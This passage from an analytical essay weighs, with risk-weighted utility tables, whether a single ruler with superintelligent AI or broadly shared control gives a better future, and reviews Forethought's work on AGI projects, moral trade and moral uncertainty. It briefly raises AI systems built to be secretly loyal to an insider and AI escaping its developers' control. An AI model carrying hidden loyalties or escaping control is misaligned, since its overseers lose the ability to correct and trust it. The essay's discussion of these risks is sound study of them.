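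Laws might help, since most legal systems already restrict blackmail and contracts signed under duress. But it is hard to define a threat exactly. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her how sad he will be without it, even if this upsets her. Forethought is not confident that groups with different values would agree to a reliable ban, or that the ban would last. Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit that they have not studied threats in depth. Very little public research exists, partly because learning about the subject can make people more likely to use threats. Any probability for this kind of disaster is therefore close to a guess.

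A single ruler would largely remove the problem, because he would have no rivals to extort and none who could extort him. He could still do terrible things for his own reasons.

### When caution favours the single ruler

The four prospects from the beginning all have an expected value of 20. Here is what they are worth under REU to choosers whose caution ranges from none (r(p) = p) to a great deal (r(p) = p³).

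| Prospect | r(p) = p | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm broad control | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Broad control with extinction risk | 20 | 17.9 | 16 | 12.8 |
| One ruler | 20 | 6.7 | −0.8 | −8.8 |
| Broad control with conflict | 20 | 7.3 | −4 | −23.2 |

With r(p) = p², this chooser still prefers sharing power to a random ruler when the danger is extinction, but not when the danger is conflict. If humanity's survival would bring a future worth 25, sharing power under the risk of extinction is worth 0.64 × 25 = 16, far above the ruler's −0.8. Under the risk of conflict, sharing power is worth −100 + 0.64 × 150 = −4, which is below −0.8.

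How bad must the conflict be for this to happen? Call its value −L, and keep its probability at 0.2 and the expected value at 20. The peaceful outcome must then be worth 25 + L/4, and the REU is

−L + 0.64 × (25 + 1.25L) = 16 − 0.2L.

This equals −0.8 when L is 84. Broad control is therefore the worse choice only if its disasters are nearly three times as bad as the −30 that the worst rulers would produce. An ordinary war that humanity recovers from would not be nearly that bad, but a future in which powers carry out many threats might be.

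The ranking is even more sensitive to the probability of conflict. Suppose peace is worth 50 and conflict −100, whatever their probabilities. With r(p) = p², the conflict prospect is worth the same as one ruler when the chance of conflict is about 18.7%. At 15% the prospect is worth 8.4, and at 10% it is worth 21.5, which is more than even calm broad control. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic conflict between future AI powers to within a few percentage points, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the conflict prospect is better or worse than one ruler.

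People who agree about all the numbers can still disagree because they are cautious to different degrees. If r(p) = p^k, choosers with k between 1 and about 1.62 prefer broad control with conflict, and those with a higher k prefer one ruler. Mildly cautious choosers accept the conflict prospect, which has the worst outcome on the list, because a little caution mainly reduces the weight on unlikely prizes. When k rises from 1 to 1.5, the weight on the brilliant ruler falls by more than half, from 0.2 to about 0.09, while the weight on reaching peace only falls from 0.8 to about 0.72. As k rises further, the weight on the brilliant ruler is already too small to fall much more, and the possible drop to −100 matters most.

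The mildly cautious chooser's preference is also very weak. Broad control with conflict never leads by more than about 1.2 points, and at k = 3 it trails by more than 14. Someone unsure how cautious to be could reasonably give more weight to the large loss than to the small gain. But that reasoning would favour one ruler over a conflict-prone world, whereas the argument for pluralism was supposed to favour sharing power for every cautious chooser.

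### Would secure power make a ruler better?

These calculations assume that the ruler's character doesn't change. In 2026, two writers on AI publicly debated how risky it would be if superintelligent AI obeyed one person or a few. Much of their disagreement was about how absolute power affects people.

The more optimistic of the two thinks that secure power tends to improve people. In his view, most people wish others more good than harm, and most of the suffering that rulers have caused came from fear, greed and ignorance. Kings crushed their rivals because a king who lost his throne could also lose his life and his family. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese because he wanted rubber. Bad information made things worse. One Soviet party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler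 with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need for anyone's labour. He could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself, and centuries of honest advice would help him correct his mistakes. The optimist puts the chance of a very bad outcome at between 1% and 10%, but stresses that he is very unsure.

He is more worried about spreading powerful AI widely. A gun gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but advanced AI could invent new weapons and build better AI. Defenders would have to keep up in every field, and the first person to use a new weapon ruthlessly might win everything. If society stopped this by watching everyone, whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

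His opponent draws the opposite lesson from Leopold, who treated Belgians well during the same years. The king's character was the same in both countries, so the opponent blames the difference in his power. A ruler who needs nobody's labour also has no practical reason to keep people around, and could replace them with creatures he likes better. He might not get honest advice either, because rulers like to hear that they are right and would demand an AI that agreed with them. If access to AI is wide, the opponent expects defences to improve along with attacks. Someone else can use AI to design the cure for a virus designed with AI in a basement, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone.

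The optimist's central claim is hard to test, because nobody has ever held power that was both absolute and secure. This weakens the historical case against him, but it also leaves him with little direct evidence. People who become kinder when they are comfortable still live among equals who can refuse them. His argument also assumes that the ruler will keep asking for the truth, though he concedes that leaders surround themselves with flatterers and may tell their AI to go easy on them. He thinks truly malevolent people probably make up less than 1% of humanity but are overrepresented among the powerful.

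Even his lowest estimate may be too high for a cautious chooser. Suppose that the random ruler has a 1% chance of creating a future worth −300, which reduces the chance of −30 from 20% to 19%. The expected value falls only from 20 to 17.3. With r(p) = p², however, the REU falls from −0.8 to −6.2, so broad control with conflict, at −4, is again the better option. This happens whenever the sadistic ruler's future is worse than about −190. A cautious chooser who fears conflict therefore has to judge both the chance of a cruel ruler and whether deliberate cruelty from a secure ruler could be much worse than the worst conflict.

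The opponent's confidence in defence is also open to doubt. A single weapon that spreads faster than anyone can respond would prove him wrong, and a cure comes too late for people who have already died. Bostrom notes that there may be no technology that can protect us from nuclear weapons. The opponent accepts that he hasn't covered every possibility, such as a machine that someone could use to hold the world to ransom. His examples also rely on the police and a national security agency having stronger AI than the attackers, and these authorities could turn that AI against the public.

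He thinks overlords are the more certain danger. If the disasters on both sides were equally bad and the good outcomes equally good, the option with the lower chance of disaster would stochastically dominate, and that would settle the choice. Attitudes to risk matter here only because the two sides' outcomes differ in value.

The two writers agreed on more by the end of the debate than at the start. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, or that it follow human values in general instead of one person's orders. The optimist also came to think that their main warnings are compatible: we should not let a small elite control transformative AI, and we should not give everyone an AI that could take over the world.

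### One AI project or several

Governments are more likely to face the narrower question of how many organisations should build the most advanced AI systems. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.

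Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them. This benefit is smaller than it first appears, because regulation could also slow the race and teams within the project might compete with each other. Rivalry also does some good, since it gives companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

A single project might also be easier to protect from thieves, with fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. That would make it harder for terrorists or reckless governments to get dangerous AI. But a single project would also be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, but cannot say whether this would outweigh the stronger motive to try.

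They are equally unsure how a merger would affect the race with China. The West might gain a longer lead by pooling its computing power, and use the extra time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, whose factories supply advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to slow down.

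The clearest drawback of merging is that it concentrates power. Without Western competitors that customers could turn to, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if an insider had built AI systems that were secretly loyal to him. The project would probably also work very closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup. A government could require the project to share its technology and submit to checks, but the project's leaders might abandon those rules once they had enough power.

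Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects would do more harm than good, although Hadshar and Davidson call this very uncertain. The guess depends partly on their view that governments could regulate and protect several projects well enough. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes its developers' control below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and that racing greatly increases it, could reasonably favour a merger.

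Suppose, for illustration, that having several projects carries a 10% chance of a conflict worth −100, and that peace is worth 50. Merging the projects would halve the chance of conflict, but someone might seize the merged project and rule alone. If that person were drawn at random from the ten possible rulers, a risk-neutral chooser should support the merger as long as the chance of a seizure was below 33%. A risk-averse chooser with r(p) = p² would accept a chance of only up to about 25%. But people who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample. If a seizure always brought one of the two worst people to power, the limit for both choosers would be about 10%. On these numbers, the kind of person who might take over matters more than how risk-averse the chooser is.

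Good design could reduce the danger whether there is one project or many. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could train and test the most advanced models, then share nearly equivalent ones with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. To stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could require it to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

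Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers another arrangement, in which governments develop AGI together. If China took part, this could ease the most dangerous race, and no member would need to control the result alone. Fewer groups would hold the technology, but authority over it would remain divided. This would count as broad control only if the members could stop whoever ran the computers from taking over. A promise to share power again after an emergency would face the same problem.

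## Whether sharing control gives up the best possible futures

The argument for pluralism also assumes that broad control has at least as high an expected value as concentrated control. This would be false if the best futures were so hard to reach that only someone who aimed directly at one could get there. A public that compromised on everything might then never reach one, while a single ruler occasionally would. Whether the assumption holds depends on how narrow the range of best futures is, and on whether a few people who aim for one can get what they need from everyone else.

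### How a good future could fall far short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that value is fragile, meaning that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value within humanity's reach. They compare each future with a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least half.

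Their main example is the society of a hundred billion happy and free people mentioned earlier. Its people could be making a terrible mistake, even though their society sounds near-best. They might own digital minds as property. They might create beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends and learn nothing, or refuse to create them when bliss is all that matters. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, their society might be too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on that view even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. The inhabitants might never notice anything wrong, because they would all have what they wanted.

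One mistake can outweigh many successes if the value of a future is the product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, and fewer than one future in a thousand scores above 0.5.

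Real factors may not multiply like this, since more of one good thing can sometimes make up for less of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore examine different kinds of moral view. On a *linear view*, value keeps rising in proportion to resources, so a mostly-great future has to use most of the reachable universe in nearly the best way. On a *satiable view*, a small share of resources is enough to achieve almost all the value.

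Satiable views can also be demanding, though they seem much easier to satisfy. Suppose we count good and bad things separately, and one star system of happy people takes us more than halfway to the limit on good. If we treat bad things the same way, one star system of misery takes us more than halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation that filled the universe could contain that much misery while using almost all its resources well, and still lose more than half the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the views that avoid this problem have other serious faults.

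They also define a future as less than half as good as the best one if a coin flip between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Suppose someone prefers the certainty of the society of a hundred billion to a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 100, she must value that society at more than 60 if she follows expected utility theory, but only at more than 36 if she follows REU with r(p) = p². Reluctance to gamble with humanity's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that ordinary good futures are close to the best.

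### Why compromise might guarantee mediocrity

Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and a public with mixed values reaches a compromise that scores 0.5 on each. The future is then worth about 0.03 of the maximum. Suppose also that a randomly chosen ruler's score on each factor is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If his five scores were unrelated, the expected value of the future under him would also be about 0.03. But people who judge well about one moral question may judge well about others too. In the extreme case, where a ruler has the same score on every factor, the expected value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Half of such rulers would do worse than the compromise, but the best would do so much better that the average is more than five times as high.

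Moderately cautious choosers still prefer the ruler. With r(p) = p², the ruler is worth about 0.048, which is more than the compromise. If r(p) = p^k, choosers prefer the compromise only when k is above about 2.4. If these numbers were realistic, the first premise of the argument for pluralism would be false, and many cautious people would also have to reject the argument's conclusion.

The example favors the ruler because it includes no future worse than extinction and assumes that he comes to power at random. People are more likely to gain sole power by force, and Forethought sees no reason why those with the right moral views would be more likely to win that contest. The example also makes shared control look worse by assuming that people blend their values and never trade.

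### When a minority can buy most of what it wants

A multi-millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar might acquire most of them, even though he controls a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Forethought uses this example to introduce *moral trade*, in which people make exchanges to improve the world by their own standards. For instance, someone who hates litter could start recycling in return for a keen recycler's promise to stop dropping litter.

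Groups can make such deals when they want resources in different places or at different times, or when they have different attitudes to risk. They can also look for a single use of resources that suits all of them. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI could help by finding good deals and making contracts impossible to break. Under these conditions, a small minority could direct most of the distant universe towards the best use, because hardly anyone else would want those distant resources.

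Trade achieves much less when two groups hold linear views and want the same resources for different purposes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why. If two groups each control half the resources and find a use that is almost perfect for both, each gets at most twice what it could have achieved alone. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred groups would need to find one use that was nearly ideal for all of them, and such a use probably doesn't exist.

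Linear views may also become more common. Few people today care what happens in distant galaxies, but once people are rich enough to satisfy every ordinary want, they may turn to things they can always use more of, such as copies of themselves or shrines in their own honour. A minority with the right values might therefore get a better deal by bargaining early, while others still want things that take few resources to provide.

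Even when the groups' values are compatible, majority bans and threats that are carried out can undo the gains. A government can also undo them by giving everyone an equal share of space and then restricting trade in it.

MacAskill's estimates of the future's value have depended heavily on these questions. He once put its expected value, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. According to Forethought, arguments about trade and moral agreement raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after closer analysis he settled on 5–10%.

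### A model of how many people should hold power

In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought models a society in which N people hold equal amounts of power. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. Everyone else is an "easygoer" who wants a good life in or near the Milky Way and cares little about what happens farther away. When society auctions off space, the easygoers bid up the price of nearby resources, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of the possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it achieves close to none.

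Suppose each powerholder independently has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. The probability that all N are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N, so the probability that at least one person bids for distant space is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. Each bidder is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so this is also the bodhisattvas' expected share, however many bidders there are. Multiplying the two gives

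expected value = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N).

Forethought's example has 1 bodhisattva and 1 rival per 10,000 people. The table shows the expected value at those rates and the REU, calculated from the same assumptions, for a chooser with r(p) = p².

| Powerholders | Expected value | REU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
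| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A single ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a near-best future. A group of 10,000 is quite likely to include at least one bodhisattva, and its expected value is more than 4,000 times that of a single ruler. By 100,000 people, the expected value has levelled off at p/(p + q), which is 0.5. Adding more people after that only brings the actual share closer to a half, which benefits a cautious chooser but not a risk-neutral one.

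The gain in expected value comes entirely from trade. If each person received an equal share of resources and could not trade it, the expected value would be 0.0001 for any number of powerholders, the same as for one random ruler. If a large group decided everything by majority vote, the expected value would be close to zero, because the bodhisattvas would almost never win. The first premise of the argument for pluralism is therefore true by a wide margin if people can trade, only just true if they divide resources without trading, and false under strict majority rule.

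These rates are guesses. Forethought supposes that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of those start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these ranges gives anything from 1 bodhisattva in 4 people to 1 in a million. If we are unsure which order of magnitude is right, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same expected value, until there are about 100,000 to a million of them. This assumes that rivals are not much more common than bodhisattvas. If 10% of people were rivals and only 1 in 10,000 were bodhisattvas, the expected value would level off at about 0.001 once a few dozen people shared power.

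### Goods that everyone values a little

Sharing power can still help when almost everyone is a rival. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values a little. Suppose each person values a galaxy of his own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person loses one galaxy of copies but gains a million galaxies of civilisations, each worth a thousandth as much to him, so the outcome is a thousand times better by his own standards.

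Forethought calls such things *moral public goods*. If people value the shared good m times as much as their private one, a deal benefits them only when at least 1/m people take part. In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and 1, so adding powerholders would be useful up to about a million. A single ruler with the same values would fill every galaxy with copies of himself, because he would have nobody to make a deal with.

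However, each person would rather keep making copies and let everyone else pay for the shared good. One stubborn person can block a contract that needs everyone's signature, and if it needs only 90%, people are tempted to leave the signing to others. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for.

Without such a government, a single ruler may do better than a public that shares control. If people's private wants have diminishing returns, a ruler can largely satisfy his own and spend the rest of his resources on the shared good, while billions of separate owners each spend most of their smaller share on themselves. A ruler might also fund shared goods if he treated his own choice as evidence about what similar beings elsewhere in the universe choose, though not everyone accepts that kind of reasoning. People who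 share control might also agree on things that aren't worth having, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively or leaving most of space empty.

### Destroyers and like-minded elites

More powerholders also means more chances of including a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin the future for everyone. Forethought gives the example of a person who triggers a physical process that destroys the universe. If each powerholder has a probability d of being a destroyer, and a single one reduces the value of the future to zero, the expected value becomes

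p/(p + q) × ((1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N).

Suppose d is 1 in 100,000 and the other rates stay the same. The expected value peaks at 0.41 with about 15,000 powerholders and falls to 0.18 with 100,000. Large groups look even worse to a cautious chooser. With r(p) = p², the REU falls from 0.18 with 10,000 powerholders to 0.06 with 100,000.

Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. If so, adding powerholders would be useful only until there were about 10,000. But Forethought doubts that one person could do so much damage, because the other powerholders could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a promise they could verify.

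People who share power may also think better about their values, because they can argue with each other as equals. Forethought expects that increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100 would bring most of this benefit. A larger group, of up to about 10,000, is more likely to include someone who has AI systems search every known moral view for insights that others have missed.

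Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. This is a tiny fraction of humanity, so the model gives little support to democracy as such. An oligarchy of 100,000 would do about as well as rule by everyone on Earth, provided its members were as varied as a random sample of humanity.

In practice, powerholders would probably be much more alike than the model assumes, especially if they had seized power together. If 1,000 powerholders formed ten blocs whose members all shared the same values, they would count as only ten people in the model, and the expected value would be 0.001 instead of 0.09. Forethought also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seek it, and assumes that the correct moral view is linear. It expects that correcting for these things would favour sharing power more widely,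 and its best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher than its models suggest. The models also leave out futures worse than extinction, which matter a great deal to a cautious chooser.

### When caution accepts mediocrity

With r(p) = p², a 1% chance of a near-best future is weighted as 1 in 10,000 when the alternative is worth nothing. Where trade works, this strengthens the case for sharing power, because a large group raises a tiny chance of success to a good one. In the model without destroyers, the REU of 10,000 powerholders is about 20 million times that of a single ruler.

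Where trade fails, risk aversion can lead a chooser to give up a chance at the best futures. Suppose majority rule would certainly produce a comfortable society worth 1% of the best future, while a single ruler would produce either the best future or nothing. A risk-neutral chooser would prefer the ruler if his chance of success was above 1%. A chooser with r(p) = p² would require a chance above 10%. If the chance was 5%, she would choose the comfortable society and give up four-fifths of the expected value.

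Her choice may be less timid than it sounds, since Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that a future far below the best could still be wonderful compared with today's world. But if the choice is permanent, she gives up any chance that later generations would do much better, so she has a strong reason to look for institutions that let minorities trade before she settles for a comfortable majority.

### Would a dictator discover the right values?

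Some people think the number of powerholders hardly matters, because even a dictator would eventually work out what is good and do it. With superintelligent advisers, he could explore moral arguments that no human has thought of. Once he had everything he wanted for himself, he might spend the rest of his resources making the world better. A surprising number of people who read Forethought's drafts held this view.

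Forethought doubts that a dictator would aim for the best possible future, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange and demanding that most people would not want to follow them. A dictator could learn the truth and not care, or avoid learning it because he suspected it would change him. If there are no such truths, the right values for each person might be whatever that person would endorse after careful reflection. People who start with different values and reflect in different ways would probably reach different conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them.

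People agree about many moral questions today, but Forethought thinks this is little evidence that they would still agree after long reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

Great wealth has not made people especially generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence of how a dictator would behave, and a dictator who had no rivals and could live for millennia would be in a very different position. But he would choose his own advisers, and today's politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook.

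Even if Forethought is too pessimistic about moral convergence, convergence gives us little reason to prefer a dictator. In its model of powerholders, p is the share of people who would come to hold the right values, and q is the share who would become rivals. The expected value of one random ruler is p, and that of a very large group that can trade is p/(p + q), which is never lower because p + q cannot be more than 1. If p is 60% and q is 20%, the ruler's expected value is 0.6 and the group's is 0.75. If everyone would come to hold the right values, both are 1. To prefer the dictator, we would need to believe that he was more likely than other people to find the right values, or that a public would be unable to trade.

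## Uncertainty about which values are right

The examples so far have placed every future on a single scale of value, but someone choosing between one ruler and shared power may not know which scale to use. She could know exactly what a ruler would build across the galaxy and still doubt that it was worth building. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that knows everything a carbon tax would do, but not how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now. Sharing power among people with different values looks like a sensible precaution, because some resources will probably go to whatever is actually valuable. How much the precaution is worth depends on which moral views we are unsure between and how we should choose when unsure.

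### Two equally credible views

Suppose we find two moral views equally credible. On each view, a future is worth 100 if all resources go to that view's aims and 0 if none do. A ruler will adopt one of the views, with a 50% chance of each, and devote all resources to its aims. On either view, the expected value of the future under this ruler is 50.

If both views are linear, an even split of the resources is worth 50 whichever view is right, while the ruler produces 100 if he happens to adopt the right view and 0 if he doesn't. Sharing therefore removes the risk without changing the expected value. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between the two, while a cautious one with r(p) = p² values the ruler at 25 and the split at 50.

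Now suppose one of the views is satiable and reaches 95 with 1% of resources. If the other 99% goes to the linear view, the future is worth 95 by the satiable view and 99 by the linear one, an average of 97. Sharing is then far better, even without risk aversion. An equal split is worth at least 95 and 50, an average of at least 72.5. Trade could raise that average to 97 if people with the satiable view cared only about nearby resources.

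### Expected choiceworthiness

These averages come from *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, the method that MacAskill and colleagues defend. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. For each option, we multiply its choiceworthiness according to each theory by our credence in that theory (how confident we are that it is true) and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total.

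A simpler rule would be to follow whichever theory seems most likely, but this can give bad results. Newberry and Ord (2021) give an example in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% credence in egoism, the view that she should only serve her own interests. Each version of utilitarianism has 9%, so under this rule she would act as an egoist, even though she is 90% sure that egoism is false.

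The simpler rule also leaves out how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, even though she is certain it is not the best option. Sharing power can be a similar compromise that nobody thinks ideal. But expected choiceworthiness favours a compromise only if it achieves enough by the standards of each view. For someone evenly split between two linear views, dividing power equally only ties with giving all of it to one.

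### Putting different views on one scale

The tie also depends on our decision to give both views a best future worth 100. Suppose the stakes are ten times as high on the second of two linear views, so that its best future is worth 1,000. The even split and the ruler who picks a view at random are then both worth (50 + 500)/2 = 275, while a ruler we know holds the second view is worth 500. A risk-neutral chooser who accepted this scale would therefore prefer that ruler to a compromise.

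The satiable example is less sensitive to the relative stakes of the two views, because the compromise takes only 1% of resources from the linear view. Giving that 1% to the satiable view remains worthwhile unless the stakes on the linear view are more than 95 times as high as on the satiable view.

Unfortunately, they are far higher than that under one natural assumption, which is that the two views agree about the value of a flourishing Milky Way. If we call that value 1, the best possible future is worth only slightly more than 1 on the satiable view. On the linear view, filling all of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies is worth 20 billion. Even a credence of one in a billion in the linear view would contribute 20 to the expected value of filling them, which is more than everything at stake on the satiable view. We would then have to follow the linear view whenever the two conflicted,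 even if we were almost certain it was false.

Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of a woman who is nearly sure that insects feel nothing. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so she spends almost all her time and money trying to relieve insect suffering. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat this as a decisive objection, and consider it unclear whether fanaticism is a mistake and whether any acceptable theory can avoid it.

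One way to stop large numbers from taking over is to *normalise* the theories, which means stretching or shrinking their scales until they have the same spread. Setting the best future at 100 and the worst at 0 on every view is a simple version. Its results can depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter and has to compare these proposals:

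| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the grant-maker finds the views equally credible and has only the first three proposals, giving both views the same range makes eradicating the disease the best choice. Adding the rat experiments increases the range on the first view from 10 to 70. Rescaling then shrinks that view's differences between the first three proposals to a seventh of their former size, and the cash transfers become the best choice. Similarly, adding a horrific war to a list of possible futures would reduce the weight given, in every other comparison, to the view on which the war is worst. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest excluding any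 option that is worse than some alternative on every view before measuring the spread, which would rule out the rat experiments.

Moral uncertainty also affects how much bad outcomes should count. In a note to Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill mentions a draft estimate that, after allowing for uncertainty between moral views, bad things should weigh about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. Under the earlier formula for threats, those weights mean a future would lose all its value if 9% to 20% of resources went to carrying out the worst threats.

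### A parliament of moral views

Another approach avoids a common scale. Newberry and Ord develop Bostrom's idea of imagining a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small minority then has something to offer, so the majority has a reason to look for a compromise. After the vote, however, we take the option with the most votes, and we can suppose that the delegates never learn this.

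In the two-view example, each side has half of the delegates and can expect 50 from the lottery. If one view is satiable, both sides gain by agreeing to the division worth 95 to one and 99 to the other. If both are linear, an even split gives neither side more than it expects from the lottery, so risk-neutral delegates have no reason to make a deal. A theory with enormous stakes gets no extra delegates, which limits fanaticism.

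Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) gives each view a share of the chooser's resources instead of votes, and lets the views' representatives bargain. This is closer than voting to how a society might divide up space. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, uses bargaining to defend splitting donations in proportion to one's credences, and points out that philanthropists already give away billions of dollars in roughly this way.

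Bargaining can go wrong when we settle connected questions one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who finds two moral theories equally credible and has two decisions to make. The first decision matters much more according to one theory, and the second matters much more according to the other. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin both times, which has an expected value of 0 according to both theories. If she considers the decisions together, she can follow each theory on the decision that matters more according to it, which is worth 9 according to both. Similarly, a convention that decided the fate of the Milky Way one year and that of the distant galaxies the next might miss a bargain that would satisfy nearly everyone.

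Newberry and Ord add that majority preferences in a moral parliament can form a cycle. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Considering all of life's decisions in a single session would solve the problem, but nobody could work out the result. They think this kind of inconsistency is almost unavoidable if one wants to avoid fanaticism.

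### Caution about morality and caution about results

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea of bargaining precise with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For two theories, it selects the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's expected values by the standards of the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the values if bargaining fails, and p₁ and p₂ are our credences. This is equivalent to maximising the average of the logarithms of the gains, weighted by credence. Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so the formula builds in a kind of risk aversion about which theory is true. It is an odd kind, because it treats ordinary chance differently from moral doubt.

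The table uses the two linear views to compare three arrangements for a risk-neutral chooser and for two cautious choosers who both have r(p) = p². One is cautious only about which view is right, so she averages over what the ruler might do before she applies the risk function. The other is cautious about the final result, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

| Arrangement | Risk-neutral | Cautious only about which view is right | Cautious about the final result |
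|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler known to hold the first view | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A ruler equally likely to adopt either view | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| An even split | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The chooser who is cautious only about morality rejects a ruler whose view she already knows, but she considers a coin flip between rulers as good as sharing power. The Nash formula gives the same ranking if failed bargaining is worth 0 on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this indifference between a coin flip and sharing against the formula. Many people who are torn between fighting poverty and helping animals want to divide their donation, and few would be equally happy to toss a coin and give everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness in 2019, but in the 2024 journal version of their article they call it an open question which approach is better.

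The argument for pluralism therefore requires caution about the final result. MacAskill and colleagues are open to such caution in principle. They hold that we should give extra weight to bad results under moral uncertainty if and only if Buchak's theory is the right way to handle ordinary uncertainty, and they take no position on whether it is. So moral uncertainty provides no independent reason for risk aversion, though it gives a risk-averse person more risks to consider.

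We could also be morally unsure how averse to risk we should be. Someone who gives equal credence to risk neutrality and r(p) = p² might average the two valuations of the ruler drawn from ten people, 20 and −0.8. The result, 9.6, is still well below the 20 of calm broad control. The philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen argued in 2015 that we cannot plausibly take moral and ordinary uncertainty into account at once. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument depends on a principle we should already reject if we are unsure how risk-averse morality requires us to be.

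### Is hedging a moral aim?

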